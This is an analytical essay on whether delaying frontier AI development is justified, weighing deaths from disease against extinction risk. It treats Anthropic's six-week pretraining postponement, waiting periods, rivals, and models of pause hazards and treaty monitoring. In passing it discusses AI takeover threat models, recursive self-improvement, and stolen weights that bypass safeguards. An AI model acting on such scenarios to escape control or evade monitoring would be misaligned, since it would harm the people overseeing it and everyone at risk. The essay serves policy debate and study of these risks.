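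A longer or broader pause might well let patients die, so the moral claim needs a separate answer. A bystander who stays on the beach while a swimmer drowns lets him die. Someone who holds back a lifeguard does something worse, and without a very good reason he may be as guilty as a killer. A company that decides not to launch its own AI is like the bystander, while a government that bans everyone's AI is like the person holding back the lifeguard. Andreessen wrote about AI that someone "prevented from existing", so his charge is strongest against a ban.

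But suppose the lifeguard's boat has a one-in-ten chance of exploding and killing everyone on the beach. Holding him back is then not obviously wrong, let alone murder. Whether it is wrong depends on how many people are drowning, how likely the explosion is and whether a short repair would make the boat safer. The person who stops the rescue still owes the swimmer a good reason, just as supporters of a ban owe one to patients. Andreessen assumes there is no such reason when he makes his charge. He lists "existential risk" among the bad ideas of a campaign against technology, but the manifesto contains no argument that the risk is small.

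If people are responsible for every death that a different decision would have prevented, then a government that delays AI is responsible for the patients who die waiting, and by the same reasoning a company whose AI kills everyone is responsible for 8.2 billion deaths. Comparing the two requires the same simple count of deaths, which gives a threshold of 0.77 percentage points for a year's delay.

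If causing a death is instead worse than failing to prevent one, and each death an AI causes counts ten times as much as a death during the delay, the threshold falls to less than 0.08 points. It returns to 0.77 points if blocking a rescue is as bad as killing. To condemn delay regardless of the risk, Andreessen would need to hold that blocking a rescue is far worse than killing, which hardly anyone believes.

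Much ordinary behaviour would also be wrong under his principle. If slowing a possible cure is murder, it is hard to see why failing to pay for a poor child's vaccines is not. Andreessen could fairly reply that declining to fund a rescue differs from obstructing one. But that reply assumes a moral difference between doing harm and failing to prevent it, which is also a reason against deploying an AI that might kill people.

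Neither side wants anyone to die, so recklessness is a better comparison than murder. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still done wrong, and so has a developer who takes a 10% risk with everyone's life for a small gain and gets lucky. A government can be reckless too, if it bans a promising medical technology without checking whether the danger is real.

### People whom AI already harms

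The letter's first footnote cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the dangers of large language models. Its listed authors objected within days. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the DAIR Institute, a research organisation that Timnit Gebru founded, called longtermism a "dangerous ideology" that ignores the harm AI does today. They named three kinds:

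- Companies exploit workers and take other people's data to build products that profit a few firms.
- Synthetic text and images reproduce prejudice and make public information less trustworthy.
- A handful of people gain power, and inequality grows.

They listed several groups of people affected, including immigrants who face automated border controls, artists whose work companies copy, and workers who develop post-traumatic stress while filtering the output of AI systems. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data, make clear when media is synthetic, and answer for the output of their products. They also rejected the idea that "our only choice is how fast to run", because companies choose what to build as well as how quickly.

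Andreessen and Gebru both appeal to the present. Andreessen sees AI as the remedy for the harm done by disease and accidents, so he thinks governments should leave developers alone, while Gebru thinks governments should restrain companies because they harm people through their use of AI. Someone who cares only about people alive today could therefore support either policy.

The harms AI causes now are easy to confuse with the illnesses it might help treat. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), a critical position paper, describes longtermism as giving the chance of extinction more weight than improvements such as building a hospital. But hospital patients are the people Andreessen hopes AI will save, and AI does not cause their illnesses.

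Gebru and colleagues were partly unfair to the letter. They wrote that it addressed none of the ongoing harms, although its signatories worried about propaganda and lost jobs and called for companies to be liable for harm. The signatories also proposed watermarks for synthetic media, which Gebru and colleagues supported. But the criticism of the letter's main demand was sound, because a pause in training larger models would not have helped workers or artists whom existing products were already harming.

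Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, made a related objection in an interview quoted by Belshaw in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. She feared that if people wait for a threat that reaches even the most privileged person in the world, they imply that harm to poor and marginalised people doesn't matter until then. Her objection is about whose suffering counts, not when it happens, so a lower discount rate would not answer it. It is a good reason to act on present harms, but not to ignore a possible catastrophe, which would kill poor and marginalised people too.

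Some critics make a more modest argument about priorities. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks, but recommends dealing with current harms first because researchers have limited resources. Whether that is wise depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how soon it could happen. If Christiano is right that a takeover could come within a year, dealing with current harms first may leave no time to prevent it.

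### Does talk of extinction distract people?

*On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) describes the quarrel as a competition for attention and money between two research communities. People in AI ethics mostly study present problems such as bias, deepfakes and privacy, while people in AI safety mostly study how to keep much more capable systems under control. Häggström expected to find each side telling the other to be quiet, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. He discloses that most of his own work is in AI safety, so his account is not neutral.

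Extinction and present harms such as bias can both get more attention if the total attention to AI's dangers grows enough. If the total is fixed, more attention to extinction means less for present harms. Häggström reports a study by Erich Grunewald, which found that AI ethics seemed to gain attention and resources during the rest of 2023, after the open letter. But the release of GPT-4 had made all kinds of AI news more popular, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from warnings about extinction.

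Experiments avoid that problem. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

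Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows their effect on ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group. The last column adjusts for the large number of comparisons.

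| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | Very nearly |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

Only one of the seven results suggests distraction, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. A small effect remains possible, since that experiment's result for impact is compatible with a fall of up to about 0.2 points. Participants in every group also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. These results are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop worrying about bias, misinformation or lost jobs.

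It is much weaker evidence about funding or legislation. Participants could rate both kinds of danger highly because they did not have to choose between them. A legislature has limited time, and a foundation cannot give the same money to two researchers. The participants were also members of the public who had just read a few headlines, whereas Gebru's complaint is about years of publicity and its influence on people with power. The second experiment included questions about support for AI policies, but the article gives no results for them.

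*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and treats the experiments as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

Warnings of extinction may have the opposite weakness of moving people too little. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have not led to lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They found that concern about AI rises when messages describe closer harms, such as unemployment and damage to mental health. If so, campaigners for a pause have a practical reason to talk about the problems that worry AI ethicists.

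### Could the two groups of critics be allies?

Häggström thinks AI ethics and AI safety are natural allies against people like Andreessen, who want companies to develop AI with few restrictions. Andreessen seems to see both as opponents, since he lists "tech ethics" and "existential risk" among his enemies. The signatories of the 2023 letter and its critics at DAIR also wanted some of the same laws. In October 2023, the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice published a joint letter calling for US policies that address both present harms and emerging threats.

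Häggström also advises safety researchers to stop appealing to future generations in public debate, although he still accepts the longtermist argument. He thinks it is simpler to tell people that AI could kill them and their families within years. This would remove one source of the quarrel, but the two sides would still disagree about whether the danger is real. Whittaker has called the danger a "ghost story". If she is right, money spent on preventing an AI takeover would do more good elsewhere, but silencing the people who warn of one could be disastrous if she is wrong. Häggström complains that AI ethicists who dismiss the risk rarely explain what is wrong with the arguments for it.

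Another reason to doubt the alliance, according to the philosopher Émile Torres, is that many safety researchers share the accelerationists' goal and will join the race to superintelligence once they think alignment is solved. Torres is partly right. The 2023 signatories looked forward to a "flourishing future with AI", while Gebru and colleagues dismissed visions of an AI utopia as a distraction. But people who disagree about whether to build superintelligence eventually can still agree that companies should not build an unsafe one now.

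### The calls for a slowdown in 2025 and 2026

In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 134,000 people have signed the call. The institute's announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, mentions lost jobs and civil liberties as well as extinction, and welcomes AI tools that help solve pressing problems. It thus addresses both harms and benefits to people alive today, though a ban would still delay any cure that only a superintelligence could find.

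By September 2026, heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown themselves. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Days later Amodei wrote that developers must improve AI more slowly, and Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

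Gebru was not persuaded either. Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, reports her view that governments should hold AI companies liable under existing laws, and that the companies' proposals are a ploy for regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Her suspicion is reasonable, but as Samrat X and Sharma (2026) point out in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, the danger may be real even if the companies' leaders are acting in their own interest. Liability also works best for harms that leave someone able to sue, so it could help an artist whose work a company has copied, but not the victims of an extinction.

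Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have gone further than the companies by proposing a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development until federal safeguards are in place. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that AI safety experts consider Amodei's plan for legislation too weak because it would still allow dangerous progress.

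## The cost of delay: Anthropic's postponed training run

On 30 November 2026, less than three months after calling for slower AI development, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the start of pretraining for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data.

### What Anthropic postponed

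Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic delayed the run to improve the model's alignment and guard its weights better. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief who copied them could run the model without the company's safeguards. He added that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if its progress by January is not good enough, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

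Much of Anthropic's work continues during the delay. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) quotes a footnote in which Amodei says that smaller-scale research continues and will make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Customers keep the models they already have, so a cancer researcher who uses Claude loses nothing yet. But customers may wait longer for new models, because Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

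More than 100 of Anthropic's technical staff are moving from building more capable models to working on alignment, security and monitoring, and dozens moved earlier. The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on better models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei sees this as a first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

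Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors do not seem to have minded the delay. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading eleven days earlier, rose almost 16% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), though other news may have moved the price.

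Some people doubted that the delay was real. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another answered that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause. Outside evaluators have begun working inside Anthropic and may be able to check whether the pause is real.

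### Six weeks or three days?

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has modelled the effect of the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, and calls this a slight underestimate. This seems hard to reconcile with Amodei's "far from all" because Amodei means the schedule for one generation of models, while Lifland is estimating when AI becomes dangerous, which also depends on the research that continues in the meantime.

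The 14-day wait could matter more, because it would apply to every new frontier model. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept to it while AI was taking over AI research, AI that can do nearly all white-collar work would arrive about four weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Even a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

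Neither group estimated how many deaths result from these delays. The last two columns below come from a separate calculation, which multiplies each delay by Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day and divides the result by the world's population.

| Measure | Delay to advanced AI | Extra deaths, at most | Cut in extinction risk that saves as many lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postponed pretraining, Lifland's estimate | 3 days | 510,000 | 0.006 points |
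| 14-day wait, Lifland | 4 weeks | 4.8 million | 0.06 points |
| 14-day wait, Gould and Bostock | 37 days | 6.3 million | 0.08 points |
| Postponed pretraining, if research made up no time | 6 weeks | 7.1 million | 0.09 points |
| 60-day wait, Gould and Bostock | 126 days | 21 million | 0.26 points |

These are upper bounds, because they would be correct only if AI ended all death on the day it arrived. The true numbers are probably far lower, since new drugs reach patients slowly. They would be lower still if a competitor developed the same medicines without waiting for Anthropic.

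So the postponement benefits people now alive if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.006 percentage points, or 0.09 if the whole six weeks are lost.

Suppose the total risk is 10% and Anthropic's future models account for a third of it. To justify a three-day delay, the company would have to reduce the risk from its own models by about 0.2%. To justify six weeks, it would have to reduce that risk by 2.6%. Nobody can measure changes this small, but with more than 100 extra people working on safety, a 0.2% reduction seems likely and a 2.6% reduction is at least plausible. The comparison with deaths from disease therefore gives Anthropic little reason to avoid the delay. A better reason would be that waiting lets a more dangerous competitor take the lead.

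### How much risk is a year worth?

For longer delays, people have proposed exchange rates between time and risk. A rate of 1% means that a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least one percentage point. Three rates come up in online debates about AI:

- About 0.7% comes from the simple count of present deaths, on the assumption that AI would prevent them all.
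- 1% is a rounder and slightly less patient version of the same idea.
- 0.1% suits someone who thinks that most people care more about their children growing up, and about humanity having a future, than about ending death from old age.

Supporters of a rate near 1% point out that societies spend far more on health care than on preventing extinction. Opponents reply that societies also spend very little on research into ageing itself, so their spending doesn't show much enthusiasm for radically longer lives either. Another guess is that a government facing the choice directly would reject even a 0.1% risk of extinction to get AI a year sooner, and would set its limit nearer 0.01%.

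The table shows what the three rates imply. The middle columns are based on a starting risk of 20% and research that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, so developers stop waiting when another year would remove less risk than the rate requires.

| Rate | Cut needed to justify six weeks | Risk at launch | Wait before launch | Chance of extinction if people took this risk every year for a century |
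|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 points | 1% | 28 years | 10% |
| 0.7% | 0.08 points | 7% | 10 years | 50% |
| 1% | 0.12 points | 10% | 7 years | 63% |

The last column is the basis of a common objection. If people accept a 1% risk of extinction every time doing so brings some benefit forward by a year, humanity will probably not survive the century. Defenders of the rate reply that they would make the trade only while developing superintelligence, and that nobody would face such choices again once a safe one existed.

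This reply works for a single launch. But companies release a series of models, and each may be more dangerous than the last. A developer who applies the rate to each model separately is much closer to the repeated gamble, and would also need a limit on total risk.

An exchange rate also doesn't account for how much risk remains. Suppose the risk is 70% and research doesn't lower it. At any of these rates, developers should launch immediately, since waiting wouldn't make the launch safer. Most people would presumably rather not launch at all, even if they cared only about those now alive, because they would prefer an ordinary lifespan to a 30% chance of a very long one.

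### When a pause lowers the risk

All these calculations need an estimate of how much risk a delay removes. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) approaches this by first separating two dangers. The danger from running an existing model grows with every month of use. The danger from training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, depends on how far capabilities advance, regardless of speed. While a pause lasts, it stops the second danger but leaves people exposed to the first.

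Gan writes the monthly hazard, or chance of catastrophe, as

(*h* + *k* × speed of progress) × *e*^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the danger from running current models, *k* is the danger from each step forward, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. This knowledge carries over to later models, so a month of safety research makes every later month less dangerous.

A month's pause is worthwhile if what researchers learn during it reduces later hazards by more than the extra month adds. Suppose the hazards still to come add up to 1, which means a 63% chance of catastrophe, and running current models adds 0.02 a month. In Gan's main scenario, a month of ordinary safety research lowers all later hazards by about 8%. The pause then removes about 0.08 and adds 0.02, so it makes people safer. If safety research were a tenth as productive, the pause would remove less than 0.01 and still add 0.02, so it would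 put people at greater risk.

What a company does during a pause therefore matters a lot. In the same scenario, a company that put all its computing power into safety research would learn almost three times as fast as one that kept safety's share at the usual 5%. A company that just sold more services to customers would learn half as fast as usual. Anthropic's delay is in between, since staff are moving to safety work while smaller-scale capabilities research continues.

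Gan's preferred plan is to do only safety research at first and then develop AI at the original speed. Computing power quadruples each year in the model, so a company that starts a year late can match the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety. In one version of the plan, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

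If a catastrophe would kill everyone, reducing its probability from 75% to 8% would save far more lives in expectation than would be lost during a delay. The plan allows a delay of at most a year, during which up to 62 million people would die, equivalent in expected deaths to as much as 0.76 percentage points of extinction risk. But the 75% is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. Gan's result shows how valuable a delay could be if that research is productive, but it doesn't establish that the research is productive.

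#### The problem of rivals

A pause by one company or country also gives its rivals time to catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock*, a companion paper (Gan, 2026), considers a country whose AI is six months behind the leader's. If the leader stops completely, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, not six, because 81% of its initial progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and this source runs out as the gap closes.

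In this model, some limits on the leader's own companies make those companies safer but the world less safe. Two examples are a cap on monthly risk and a rule that companies may use only older models for AI research. Both slow the leader mostly near the end, when AI is most dangerous, so the follower can catch up at that point. Rules that spread the delay more evenly over the whole period do not have this effect. Amodei's waiting period works like the rule on older models. But it lasts weeks, compared with nine months in the AI Futures Project's example, so this concern applies to it only weakly.

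Anything that stops knowledge from reaching the follower gives the leader more time. This is another argument for Anthropic's aim of better protecting its weights, which would make it harder for a rival to catch up by stealing them.

But the closest competitors are other American companies. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic's refusal to stop unilaterally. In the commenter's example, AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops it quickly and a 60% chance if anyone else does, so stopping and letting a competitor win would double the risk of it going badly, from 20% to 40%.

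In the same example, if a six-week delay made it five percentage points more likely that a competitor would lead, it would add one point of risk, more than ten times the 0.09 points that would offset the deaths. If these numbers are right, the race is a much better argument against delay than disease is. But the numbers are guesses, and a company has an interest in believing that its competitors are more dangerous than it is. Six weeks also might not change who leads, since competitors may slow down too.

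Lifland thinks both the delay and Amodei's proposed laws fall well short of what is needed, because making superintelligence safe will take many years and the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China. Lifland wants AI research to stop as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail, Lifland wants American developers to continue as slowly as they can without losing to China.

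Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes careful companies can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this last claim without really arguing for it. The objection matters because if Lifland is right about how long safety will take, a delay of a few weeks is mainly useful as practice for a longer one.

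### Could a pause become permanent?

Some opponents of a pause fear that it would never end. For people now alive, that would be much worse than a short delay. If AI would end all death, a 1% chance that the six-week delay became permanent would mean up to 82 million expected deaths, more than ten times as many as from the six weeks alone. This figure is also an upper bound, since most of those people would live for decades without AI.

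Anthropic's delay seems very unlikely to be permanent. The company can end it at any time and has strong commercial reasons to do so. Its competitors would continue developing AI anyway.

International agreements may also tend to end too soon. In Gan's second model, two countries agree to stop advancing AI but keep building computer chips. With more chips, a country that cheats can reach the frontier faster, and the other has less time to respond. Each must then pay for closer monitoring, until the agreement is no longer worth the cost. In the main example, this happens after about 19 months. If the two countries also carry out matching safety research that each can verify, the agreement can last about 25 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to almost 32. If monitoring costs twice as much as assumed, no agreement is possible.

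The AI Futures Project's own plan includes a pause from 2035 to 2040, which is far longer than any of these. An inspection system strong enough to sustain a pause for five years might also sustain it for fifty, so the fear that a pause will become permanent is most reasonable when the pause works well. Governments could reduce this risk by deciding in advance what evidence would end the pause, or by making it lapse unless they renew it. But an automatic end date may arrive before the AI is safe.

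A bad ban is also easier to correct than extinction because later governments can repeal it, although repeal would not help patients who had died in the meantime. Someone who cares about future generations therefore has good reason to prefer the reversible mistake. For someone who cares only about people now alive, a sixty-year ban would be almost as bad as a permanent one.

### Who may take the risk?

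The comparison so far has covered whether waiting prevents more deaths than it causes, but not whether a company has the right to risk everyone's life. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that anyone on course to destroy the world must take every chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever competitors do. He had earlier compared AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first proposal to slowing down to 50 km/h. After reading Amodei's second essay, he thinks 85 km/h would be more accurate than 50.

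He illustrates this with the 14-day wait. If an AI that people can no longer stop is six model generations away, six such waits add up to 84 days. He writes that he would normally be delighted to gain almost three months of life, but that Amodei could also abandon the project.

Häggström takes one side in a wider debate about whether AI companies should stop unilaterally and raise awareness of the danger. His principle is persuasive when stopping would delay a catastrophe. It is harder to apply when a company believes someone more reckless would take over the work, because stopping might then bring the catastrophe closer. Still, being safer than a competitor does not give a company permission to endanger other people. A driver who has had three drinks may be a better choice than one who has had six, but passengers can object to both, especially if nobody asked for their consent.

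Many people who build AI share some of this unease. *Pacing the Frontier*, which now has 1,386 signatories, says every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei wants Congress to let the government block the training or deployment of a model that poses an unacceptable risk to the public. Such a law would give American voters some say, but they make up only about 4% of the people at risk.

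In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults. It found that 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it, while only 5% supported fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for a ban, and the 64% combines people who want to wait with people who want to stop for good. The poll also does not measure how much risk people would accept for a cure for cancer, or how long they would let sick people wait for one. It is good evidence that few Americans want developers to hurry regardless of safety, but it does not show whether they would prefer a six-week delay or a ten-year one.

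Consent also requires telling people how large the risk is, and the available estimates are far apart. The AI Futures Project's 75% estimate assumes development at full speed, whereas a commenter on StanislavKrym's post says that Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of disaster at around 15% to 25%. With a range this wide, nobody can tell whether six weeks of work has lowered the risk by 0.006 points or by 0.09.

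Any estimate may also go out of date quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recently reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to ABC News, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that help from AI explains much of the speed-up. If today's models are safe mainly because they cannot yet do much harm, that protection will shrink as models improve. Even a sound judgment about today's models may not apply to the one Anthropic plans to start training in January.
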